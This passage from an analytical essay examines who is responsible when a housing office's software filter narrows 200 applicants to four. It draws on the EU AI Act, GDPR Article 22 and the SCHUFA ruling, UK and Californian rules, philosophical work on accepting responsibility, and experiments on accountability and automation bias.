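The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential services such as social housing. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it does at least one of the following:

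- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

The reason for the exemption is that such systems typically do not materially influence the outcome. It never covers systems that profile people.

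The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "preparatory" much more narrowly than its everyday meaning, which seems to cover a shortlist because the officer makes her choice afterwards. Preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking documents. A program can also qualify if it gives a case handler general information, such as the legal provisions that apply to a type of benefit, but not if it evaluates the particular case.

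The Commission is similarly strict about procedural tasks. A program may sort a visa applicant's documents into fixed folders, but it loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them in a way that evaluates them, or labels some as less useful.

Several of the Commission's examples resemble the housing office's system. One is a recruitment tool that scores applicants and shows recruiters the "top 5 candidates". The recruiters can review, override or supplement the ranking, but the Commission considers the tool high-risk because its scores and rankings are a primary input to the decision. A second system uses applicants' income, household size, age, employment status and location to determine the urgency and priority of their applications for social housing. The Commission considers it high-risk whether it replaces the human decision or only influences it. A program that flags benefit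 claims for possible fraud is also high-risk. A human investigates each flagged claim, but the flag alone can delay or suspend a payment.

The Commission would exempt a program that checks whether an applicant holds a professional licence, or a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age. If the chatbot gives legal answers about that applicant's eligibility, it is high-risk. Software that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption depends on the case handler actually doing so, and Mastrianni and colleagues warned that people may check summaries less critically than recommendations.

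The distinction between searching and shortlisting may also be hard to maintain. The European Commission would exempt a system that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search. It considers a system high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the system returns a shortlist of people who meet them. In both cases, the recruiter sets the criteria and ends up with fewer names. The difference seems to be whether the recruiter or the software does the matching. That will be unclear if the database's search function uses AI to judge which CVs match.

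Under the draft, a provider (a company or body that develops the system) cannot escape the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. The Commission reasons that a human's presence does not change the system's purpose. The human's role can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but it does not exempt a system that does more. The Commission also wants to prevent providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. If one module scores applicants and another only displays the top four, the two count as a single system when their joint output materially influences the decision.

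Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or economic situation. Predicting whether a household will pay its rent is profiling, but grouping people by age is not necessarily, because it may not involve any prediction or judgement about them. Under Article 6(3), a high-risk system that profiles people stays high-risk even if the overseer hardly uses its output. The rule is therefore stricter than a test of influence, but regulators don't have to argue about how much a prediction affected the result.

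For systems that do not profile people, the provider must judge, before selling the system or putting it into use, how much it is likely to influence decisions. The provider must document this assessment and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Judging in advance means nobody has to wait for harmful decisions to accumulate, but the classification will not reflect differences in how offices use the system, such as when one housing office treats a list as a rough guide and another follows it every time.

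The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. It accepted comments until 23 July 2026, ahead of formal adoption, according to *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a page on its help site for the Act. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as social housing software, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already in use by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, however, the European Commission gives a deadline of 2 August 2030, even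 if the design stays the same.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for some contracts, for decisions that legislation authorises, and for explicit consent. (Consent raises problems of its own.)

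Read literally, the article is easy to avoid, because an organisation can have a person take the last step. The Court of Justice limited this possibility in December 2023, in case C-634/21, which concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind their score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

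The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges were also concerned that, if the score were mere preparation, the applicant would have nobody to turn to who was both responsible under Article 22 and able to explain the score. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have made no decision under the article, while the lender would have made the decision but generally could not have explained the score.

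If a lender refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, and its staff look at little else, the score is probably the decision. The score is probably just one piece of evidence if the lender also examines income, savings and existing loans, and often lends to people with low scores. The court did not set a refusal rate at which a score becomes the decision.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that a lender relies on the score. The score and the lender's own analysis may reflect the same unpaid bills, in which case they would usually agree even if staff never saw the score. As with the housing office's shortlist, the lender could check for reliance by having staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the score.

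The SCHUFA judgment interprets the current wording of Article 22, which may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a new version that would make it easier for companies to use solely automated decisions for contracts. The new version keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the question in SCHUFA would still arise. The proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

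### What the human has to contribute

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept when it left the EU. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

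The Act does not explain further what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can make regulations about particular kinds of case. Most overseers fall between two extremes. An official who approves 300 results in a morning without opening a file is not meaningfully involved, while one who reads each file and sometimes reaches a different result almost certainly is.

The Act also loosened the rules on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now generally make them if they inform the person affected and let that person contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data.

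California has a more detailed definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties that apply to them. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the person must:

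- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a large private landlord scores prospective tenants. Under the rules, there is human involvement if its letting agent understands what the score measures, reads the references and can accept a low-scoring tenant, but not if the agent rejects everyone below a certain score without reading anything else.

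These conditions are close to the ones philosophers set for moral responsibility, since they require both knowledge and control. They do not mention time, although an agent with thirty seconds per application could analyse little.

An earlier draft of California's rules would also have covered technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, such as a score that a reviewer used as the main reason to accept or reject someone. The regulator dropped this part in 2025. In California, a score can therefore strongly influence a decision without the rules applying, as long as a competent person reviews it and could decide otherwise. The EU's Court of Justice might well treat the same score as a decision.

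### The four files under each test

The housing officer still sees four of 200 files, in no particular order, and cannot open the rest. The tests lead to different results for her office:

| Test | What it examines | Result for the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, third criterion | The form of the output | Does not apply; by analogy, a list of four would pass |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The expected influence of the software's task, and whether it profiles people | High-risk, if the filter is an AI system |
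| GDPR, Article 22 after SCHUFA | The influence on the final outcome | Arguably an automated decision for the 196 applicants off the list, but not for the four on it |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The human's part in the decision | Depends on what "the decision" is |
| California's rules | The human's knowledge, review and authority | Do not apply to a city; could apply to a private landlord |

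The FDA's third criterion is the easiest to satisfy because it doesn't depend on how many options the software removed. But if the FDA's rules covered housing, the office would struggle to meet the fourth criterion. The officer can't review the basis for the selection because she sees neither the reasons for it nor the excluded files.

Under the AI Act, removing the ranking from the screen does not help the office, because its filter still evaluates applicants for social housing and determines which of them can get the flat. If the filter selects by medical need or predicted tenancy success, it also seems to profile applicants, which would rule out any exemption. The office has a better argument if the software only applies a points formula that people wrote. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and a fixed formula may not meet that definition. The formula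 could then exclude the same 196 households without triggering the Act's high-risk duties.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers such a formula too, because it applies to any solely automated processing of personal data that leads to a sufficiently serious decision. Suppose the officer reads all four files and houses household B. She rejected the other three herself, so the decision about them was not solely automated. The filter removed the other 196 without anyone reading their files, and the officer could not have chosen them. In SCHUFA, a lender was free to ignore the score. The filter has more influence over the applicants it removes than the score had, so it would be strange if the court's reasoning covered the score but not the filter.

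The office could reply that missing one flat does not affect anyone significantly enough, because 199 of the 200 applicants will miss out whoever it chooses, and they all stay on the register. That is a fair point about a single vacancy, but it is much less convincing if the same filter keeps a household off every list for years.

The British test raises a similar question about what counts as one decision. If the decision is who gets the flat, the officer was involved, perhaps meaningfully. But if there is a separate decision about whether each family gets it, no human was involved in most of them. The second reading seems better, because significance under the Act means significance for the individual whose data the office uses. It would also prevent an organisation from automating thousands of refusals and then citing a careful choice among the few people left as evidence of human involvement.

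A private landlord using this software would face the same problem under California's rules. The landlord's letting agent might fully understand the four files but have no authority to accept a tenant whose file is not among them. Giving her access to all 200 files would help the landlord only if she also reviewed the relevant ones. Under the Commission's draft, that access would not by itself take an AI filter out of the high-risk category.

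The clerk recorded the family of five as a family of two. If a court finds that a British housing office's filter made a solely automated decision about them, they could ask for a human to look at their case, and that person might notice the mistake. If the court instead finds that the officer's choice among the other files makes it a human decision, they lose that particular right, even though she never saw their application.

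## Can consent make someone responsible for an automated allocation?

The law leaves open who is responsible, so the housing office could try to settle this by agreement. Its director could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the filter does, or the office could write that responsibility into its officers' contracts. It could also ask applicants to sign a form agreeing that software will draw up the shortlist.

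An overseer who consents takes on a duty to other people, while an applicant who consents gives up some of her grounds for complaint.

### A blank cheque

The idea of accepting responsibility for a machine in advance comes from military ethics. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued against using robots that choose their own goals in war, because nobody could fairly be held responsible if one killed surrendering soldiers. Punishing the robot would be pointless, since it can't suffer, and punishing a person who didn't control it would be unfair.

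Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that Sparrow overlooked an option. A person of high enough rank could accept responsibility in advance for everything the robots do, even if nothing else connects her to their acts. They call this "blank check" responsibility and would make it a condition of holding the office. In return for the prestige of the post, and the credit if the robots behave well, she accepts blame and punishment for events she can't predict.

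Champagne and Tonkens admit that assigning responsibility by consent works by the same mechanism as scapegoating, since in both cases people blame someone who may not have caused the harm. They argue that it is fair because that person agreed to it. A ship's captain already accepts blame for her officers' conduct in this way when she takes command.

The proposal could also prevent some harm. A commander who expects to be punished for harm the robots cause has a strong reason to test them, and Champagne and Tonkens say that the army shouldn't deploy them if nobody will sign. The army might punish one signatory and find another, but they expect people in visible positions to become less willing to sign after repeated disasters. They also say that without the proposal, the army would probably use the same robots with nobody responsible for them.

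They were writing only about fully autonomous robots. They thought that whoever programmed or switched on the weapons of the time was already responsible for what those weapons did. A housing filter is much more like those weapons, but in the housing office the clerk, the developer, the manager and the officer each controlled or knew too little. Still, if the director agreed in advance to answer for whatever the filter did, the family of five would at least know whom to ask.

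### Answering without being at fault

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that people can't make themselves blameworthy by signing something. Blaming the commander is a mistake if she did everything right, whatever she agreed to, and if she did something wrong, people can blame her for that without her agreement. Kiener compares this to hatred, which doesn't become fitting just because someone declares that she deserves it.

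Criminal law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, but Kiener points out that such offences are usually minor, carry little stigma, and place the burden on whoever profits from the activity. None of this would be true of convicting a commander whose robots kill civilians. Her consent would make punishment fairer only if it gave her real control, but she would consent just once, on taking the post, without knowing what harm might follow. The army could instead let her decide each time whether to consent, but then she could refuse, and there might again be nobody responsible.

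This objection seems right about blame for the machine's own errors. But acceptance may still matter when someone is at fault, because accepting a role can create duties, and breaking them is a fault. Suppose the director promises that someone will read 50 rejected files a month, then lets the checks lapse. If a check would probably have caught the clerk's error, the family can blame the director for breaking a promise she didn't have to make.

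Kiener thinks a person can take on answerability, which includes a duty to explain the harm and may bring further duties, such as apologising or taking precautions against a repeat. Someone can accept answerability before or after the harm by saying so.

In his main argument, Kiener compares willingly becoming answerable with making a promise. The philosopher David Owens holds that promises bind us partly because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have a similar interest. They want someone to owe them an explanation, and they want to decide for themselves whether to insist on it. Otherwise their injury is treated as bad luck. If there is a responsibility gap, only someone's willingness to become answerable can satisfy that interest.

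Kiener argues that the victims' interest doesn't create the duty by itself, because wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't give them one. A man may badly want his neighbour to be obliged to paint his house, but the neighbour still isn't. A victim's *need* for an explanation might create a duty to help, but usually a vague one that doesn't give her a claim against anyone in particular. An apology from someone who isn't responsible also only expresses regret.

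Kiener also suggests that people who deny that responsibility gaps exist could see acceptance as a transfer of responsibility from a group, whose members may each have only a small share, to one person who becomes the main holder. He doesn't work out the details, but this idea fits the housing office better than the military example does. The risk is that the others will think the transfer releases them from responsibility. Even if the director agrees to explain the family's exclusion, the manager is still at fault for shortening the list without checking the consequences.

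Not all answerability depends on consent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people who set the terms on which an AI agent acts are answerable regardless of fault, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The paper is about software that carries out long tasks by itself, but the reasoning also applies to a filter. The manager could have tested a list of four before using it, and so owes the family an explanation even without having signed anything.

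### How far from one's own acts?

In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2012) also argues that people can make themselves responsible by an act of will, but only for some things. We are responsible for our own actions whether or not we accept it. Enoch says he can't take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's owning slaves, because those acts are too far from anything he did. He calls the cases in between penumbral. They include the acts of one's young children or one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. We are not responsible for these until we take responsibility, but we may have a moral duty to take it.

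Enoch developed the view in response to Bernard Williams, whose best-known example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would think badly of the driver if he simply remarked that he wasn't to blame. On Enoch's account, they can be right even if the driver isn't responsible, because he has a duty to *take* responsibility.

The family's exclusion is a penumbral case for the manager because it was an unintended consequence of limiting the list to four. It is further from the officer, because nothing she did caused it. She is more like a citizen whose country has done wrong. If she has a duty, she could probably fulfil it by pursuing the family's complaint within the office, without accepting blame for the filter.

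Kiener finds the idea of a penumbra too vague. He requires the person to have been involved in developing or using the system, and he considers both how close she was to the outcome and how important her contribution was. An unconnected volunteer might insult the victims or distract attention from the people who should answer. The two criteria can conflict, since the officer is closest to the outcome but the developer contributed more to the exclusion.

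### Staff who can't easily refuse

Champagne and Tonkens accept that forced consent doesn't count. If someone forces an unwilling person to accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, the person who forced her is arguably responsible for what it does. They also suggest that frontline soldiers could formally record that they are unwilling to use the robots and don't accept partial responsibility for them.

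In a housing office, the pressure would be more ordinary. The office might add a line to the job description making officers responsible for every allocation they sign, and an officer who objected might lose her job. She would also get neither prestige nor any say over whether to use the filter, which were most of what made the exchange seem fair in the commander's case.

An employer could reply that every job comes with duties, and that needing the salary doesn't make them void. A nurse, for example, has to explain a medication error even though she needs her salary. Kiener defends his own proposal in a related way, arguing that institutions may make answerability a condition of certain posts because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment.

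This reply works for the officer's choice among the four files, which she can explain. But she can't explain why the other 196 never reached her, and a duty she can't perform doesn't help the family. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls it "nominal responsibility" when someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. In the experiments on delegation, people punished intermediaries who had no fair option, and an officer who agrees to answer for the filter could also become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she didn't control.

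Faas and colleagues recommend telling overseers clearly where their responsibility ends, partly so that nobody can use them as scapegoats. The officer's contract could state that she answers for her choice among the files she sees, but not for how the software selected them. This would protect her, as a recorded objection protects a soldier. It would help the family only if someone more senior agreed to answer for the selection.

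### What an overseer has to know

Even a willing overseer can accept responsibility only if she has some idea of what she is accepting. The main example in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) is Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects April, a Black applicant, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't responsible for the discrimination because, although he knows he is rejecting April, he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her.

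A form signed in advance wouldn't change this, because Herbert would know no more about April's case than before. Signing one could still make him answerable in Kiener's sense. Baum and colleagues doubt that this is enough for victims of discrimination, who should be able to resent and blame someone as well as get an explanation. If they and Kiener are both right, accepting responsibility in advance can get April an explanation, but it can't give her someone to blame for the discrimination unless somebody was also at fault.

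In a second version of the story, the system gives Herbert a shortlist of its top three candidates. April isn't on it, although he had put her in his own top three. His reasons, including her work experience and grades, were good but not conclusive. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without knowing why the system left her out, Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the system or his own judgement.

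Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert can't always go by whichever has the better track record, because the records may be equally good, or hard to establish for a task like finding the best applicant. They conclude that the system should give reasons as people do with one another, by naming the few considerations that mattered most. If those were April's university and postcode, for example, Herbert might notice that both were associated with race.

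Unlike Herbert, who could disagree with the shortlist because he had read April's application, the housing officer has never seen the family's file. Even if the system accurately reported why it had excluded the family, "household of two, low priority" might look sensible to her. The family would spot the mistake at once, so an overseer who agrees to answer for a filter should also agree to give its reasons to the people it excludes.

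Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires the right intentions as well as the control and knowledge that make someone morally responsible. An overseer's signature may be evidence of those intentions, but it doesn't give her any more control or knowledge.

The director can take on a duty to answer with less knowledge than she would need to deserve blame. She must be able to find out afterwards why the filter removed a particular household, but she doesn't have to foresee every wrongful exclusion. If the supplier keeps the criteria secret, as SCHUFA did with its weights, she can't give the explanations she is promising.

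She should also know roughly how many errors she is agreeing to answer for. Suppose the office fills 300 flats a year, each with 200 applicants and a list of four. The filter excludes applicants 58,800 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those exclusions results from a data error, the director will have about 59 mistakes to explain. If it is one in 20, she will have 2,940, and it would be hard to defend using the filter at all. Signing without asking for this figure would itself be a fault, so people would have a reason to blame her that doesn't depend on her consent.

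### What an applicant can agree to

Champagne and Tonkens support their proposal with a comparison to medicine, where consent by the person affected is most familiar. As Kiener explains the comparison, a patient who consents to an operation permits the doctor to proceed and takes responsibility for its inherent risks. She can't complain if one of those risks occurs, as long as the doctors meet professional standards.

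Suppose a hospital offers a patient a kidney from a donor who is more likely than usual to have had an infection. A surgeon explains the risk, how the hospital will monitor her, and what waiting for another kidney would involve. She accepts, and later develops the infection even though everyone did their job properly. The hospital still owes her care and an explanation, but she can't say it imposed the risk on her.

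A patient who accepts a higher-risk kidney accepts the risk that remains after competent screening, so her consent doesn't cover a laboratory's mix-up of the donor's test results. Her consent also doesn't show that the offer was fair. If an outdated blood test had made the allocation software pass her over for three safer kidneys, she would have chosen freely between the higher-risk kidney and more waiting, but she could still fairly complain that those were her only options.

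She also can't consent on behalf of the other patients on the waiting list. Most medical consent concerns a risk to the person who gives it, but an allocation also affects everyone else who wanted the same organ. If the software wrongly ranked another patient below her, her agreement doesn't justify that patient's loss.

It would help if all the candidates agreed to the procedure. If 200 housing applicants agree to draw lots for a flat, the 199 losers can't complain that they lost. But an applicant whose name was left out of the draw can complain, because she didn't agree to that. Similarly, applicants who accept selection by medical need have a weaker complaint when a sicker household gets the flat. But they have not agreed to let a typing error decide, or to a hidden rule that penalises irregular incomes.

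Applicants also need to know what they are agreeing to. Bleher and Braun note that disclosing the grounds for a treatment decision can help patients give informed consent, but that this is hard with the most complex systems. An applicant who signs a form saying "I agree to the use of AI" learns almost nothing about how she might lose out on the allocation.

Under European data protection law, a person who consents to an automated decision can still contest it. Article 22(2)(c) of the GDPR allows an organisation to make a solely automated decision with serious effects if the person gives explicit consent. Article 22(3) then requires safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view, and to contest the decision. The family of five could therefore consent and still challenge the mistake in their file.

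This exception would probably not apply to a city's housing office. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people may withdraw it at any time. According to the regulation's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, consent is not a valid basis when there is a clear imbalance between the two sides, particularly when one is a public authority.

### When refusing costs the flat, the organ or the benefit

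A terrible alternative doesn't by itself make consent unfree. Suppose a patient is offered the higher-risk kidney, which has a 1% chance of passing on an infection. If she keeps waiting, she has a 6% chance of dying within a year. She may feel that she has no choice, but if that made her consent invalid, very sick people could hardly consent to any treatment. The hospital didn't cause the shortage of kidneys, and its offer gives her an option she would otherwise lack.

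It would be different if the hospital moved a patient to the bottom of the waiting list for refusing. She would then lose a place she already had, and the hospital would be using the threat of that loss to get her agreement. So the important comparison is between what happens to a patient who refuses and what she was entitled to anyway.

The clearest case of consent that isn't free seems to be when an agency will pay an eligible claimant her benefit only if she accepts an automated assessment and gives up her right to challenge it. The agency is making her give something up for a benefit she is already owed. None of the 200 applicants is entitled to the flat, but each is entitled to fair consideration. An applicant can therefore freely agree to automated shortlisting if the office will otherwise have a person read her file in time for the same vacancy, but not if it will otherwise remove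 her from the register.

The office might object that reading files takes too much staff time. If ten applicants refuse the software and each file takes 15 minutes, the office needs two and a half extra hours per vacancy, which it can probably manage. If 150 refuse, it needs 37.5 hours, or about a working week. It might then be reasonable to make these applicants wait somewhat longer, since the delay would reflect the extra work. But a household in urgent need might still sign because it couldn't wait.

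Offering the choice can also leave applicants worse off. Champagne and Tonkens mention the philosopher David Velleman's idea that people would be better off never having to make some choices. They deny that accepting the blank cheque has to be such a choice, which is plausible for a president. For an applicant, it depends on the terms of the form. If she has to agree to treat the shortlist as final, she must either give up a complaint she could previously have made or risk her chance of a home.

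### Four clauses the office might write

The office's forms might contain any of these clauses:

| Clause | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|
| "The director will explain any exclusion to the applicant and can suspend the filter." | The director, who can investigate and change the system |
| "Officers are responsible for every allocation they sign." | The officer, even for exclusions she can't see |
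| "Software may shortlist me by medical need. I can ask for a person to read my file instead, without losing my place." | The applicant accepts losing under that rule, and the office answers for mistakes |
| "I accept the shortlist as final." | The applicant, even for mistakes she has no way of detecting |

The director's clause keeps her answerable only if she could have declined to use the filter, can find out why it removed someone, and makes the promise to the applicants. The last condition matters because only the person who receives a promise can insist on it. An officer who accepts responsibility in her employment contract makes that promise to her employer. The employer can use it to discipline her, but the family of five gets no right to an explanation.

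The applicant's agreement leaves the office answerable if she knows the rule, can refuse without a penalty, and keeps the right to challenge errors. An office that drops these conditions and uses the second and fourth clauses together would have signed agreements from the officer and every applicant, but none from the manager who set the list at four or the director who approved the filter.

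## Does public acknowledgement make decision-makers more careful?

Public acknowledgement is an open statement, made before, after or at the time of a decision, that a named person or body is responsible for it. The housing director's promise to answer for the filter would not count if she made it in a memo that only her deputy reads, because the family of five would never learn that they could hold her to it.

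What public acknowledgement can achieve depends on when it happens. Before the office starts using the filter, a public register could name the director as its owner. When the officer picks a household, she could sign her reasons, and the office could write to all 200 applicants about how the software had treated them. After someone discovers the clerk's error, the office could admit it, apologise and offer the family the next suitable flat. An apology comes too late to prevent this family's loss, but a register or a signature could prevent it, though only if people decide differently when they expect to answer for their decisions.

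### When expecting questions improves thinking

Psychologists have run experiments on this for decades. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed them to find out when having to justify oneself reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. According to the summary in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), the benefits were usually greatest when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves and did not know their audience's views.

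Tetlock said in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He added that for accountability to help, people must respect the audience they answer to and must not feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done.

An example shows why these conditions matter. If the officer knows that the councillor reviewing her choice favours families with children, the easiest way to prepare is to choose such a family. If she doesn't know the reviewer's views, she has to consider the objections of someone who cares most about illness and of someone who cares most about waiting time. If she hears about the review only after posting the letter, she will probably look for reasons to support the choice she has made.

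*Do the Right Thing* studied advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, write that accountability has made people better at judging how likely they are to be right and more attentive to evidence against their views. It has also made them more defensive, more reluctant to abandon a failing investment and more easily distracted by irrelevant facts. Hall (2015) also lists increased age stereotyping as a harm.

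Public acknowledgement doesn't automatically create the helpful kind of accountability. Wilkins points out that in real workplaces people usually know who their audience is. A housing officer knows that her manager wants flats filled quickly, and she can guess which tenants would attract bad press. Publishing her name would increase the pressure to avoid bad press, which might conflict with housing the person in greatest need.

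### Judging the method or the result

It also matters whether the audience asks how people reached a decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). Tetlock and Mellers compare the two for American intelligence analysts, who often have to forecast events they can't control.

One argument for process accountability is fairness, since a sound forecast can fail through bad luck. Another is that people can manipulate results. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose every year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services early, at a cost to the company. But a process can also become a ritual in which staff may focus on looking rigorous and reviewers who think alike may approve one another's work. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the process, but also identifies blind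 spots in that research.

Both kinds could go wrong in the housing office. If the director judges officers by how many tenancies last, the officers have a reason to avoid households with irregular incomes. If she checks whether they read every file on the screen and wrote down a reason, an officer can pass while the family of five stays off every list. A process standard would help that family only if it also applied to the manager, who would have to show how he tested a list of four before introducing it.

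Tetlock and Mellers also suggest that accountability may change which mistakes people make without reducing the total. Suppose an official decides whether applicants are ill enough to get priority, and she gets into trouble only when she accepts someone who isn't. She will start to demand more evidence, so she will accept fewer people who don't qualify and turn away more who do, without getting any better at telling them apart. An audit of only the people she accepted would make her look more careful.

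### Tests with automated aids

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how badly people can do with an automated aid when nobody holds them accountable. Eighty students completed simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a program that announced events and told them what to do. It did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

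Of the six unannounced events, students with the program missed an average of 2.44, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the program also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the program wasn't. They still responded correctly more often overall (88.7 times out of 100, against 83.7), so total performance alone would give an employer no reason to worry.

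Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, then tested whether accountability reduced such errors. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and obeyed fewer wrong instructions.

This result did not fully carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can't add much.

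In a simulated combat task, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found that 52 students made more identification errors with a 60% reliable aid than with an 80% reliable one, unless they were held accountable. In 2019, Wilkins found few other studies of accountability with automation, and none that established how long the effect lasts. An officer who takes more care in the week after her name goes on a register may not do so a year later.

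Experiments with current AI systems have given conflicting results. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students on a university data science course 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. The students then received eight suggestions from an AI model for improving it. The researchers had deliberately made four of the suggestions flawed. For example, one cited an invented theory and another proposed irrelevant data. The main comparison involved 129 students, some of whom only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why.

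| | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject only | 65% | 81% |
| Accept or reject, with written reasons | 41% | 86% |

These figures make it possible to check whether the students had merely become pickier. Signal detection theory, which Tetlock and Mellers also use, measures how well someone separates good items from bad ones:

$$d' = z(\text{share of sound items accepted}) - z(\text{share of flawed items accepted})$$

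The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If someone accepts sound and flawed suggestions equally often, $d'$ is 0. It was about 0.5 for students who gave no reasons and about 1.3 for those who did. If giving reasons had only made students pickier, $d'$ would have stayed at 0.5, and a drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions to 41% would have come with a drop in acceptance of sound ones to about 60%. This rough calculation from group averages suggests that writing reasons helped students tell sound suggestions from flawed ones.

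Even so, students who gave reasons accepted two in five flawed suggestions. Tao and colleagues found that many of the reasons were superficial and that some students lacked the knowledge to spot the problem.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) found that a different kind of accountability made people less accurate. He recruited 220 people to identify 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half also knew that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

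People expecting this review used the AI 4.5 percentage points less, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They had nothing to gain from impressing a stranger on a call of a minute or two. Almog suggests the effect could be stronger at work, where people care more about what colleagues and managers think of them. He also found larger effects among participants from ethnic minorities, so publishing such figures about staff might affect some people more than others.

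The main difference between the two experiments seems to be what people expected to account for. Tao and colleagues asked students for their reasons, and the students then discriminated better. Almog told people that he would look at how often they used the AI, and they changed how often they used it, which made them less accurate. A housing office that published how often each officer rejects a shortlist might therefore get more rejections without getting better ones. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differed and the students didn't face an individual review.

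Financial consequences can solve part of the problem. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 853 people received either AI advice, whether or not they wanted it, or none. Paying for correct answers made people with advice more accurate and more likely to override it, but they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people without advice. Sometimes the most useful thing an overseer can say is "I can't tell from these four files", and raising the stakes may not be enough to make her say it.

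All these experiments used systems that recommend an answer or announce an event. Writing reasons would plausibly also help someone choose from an unranked list, since she would have to compare the options, but none of the experiments tested this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered trial due to run until December 2027, examines what happens when people are accountable for an AI tool's errors in forecasting product demand.

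### Signatures and oaths

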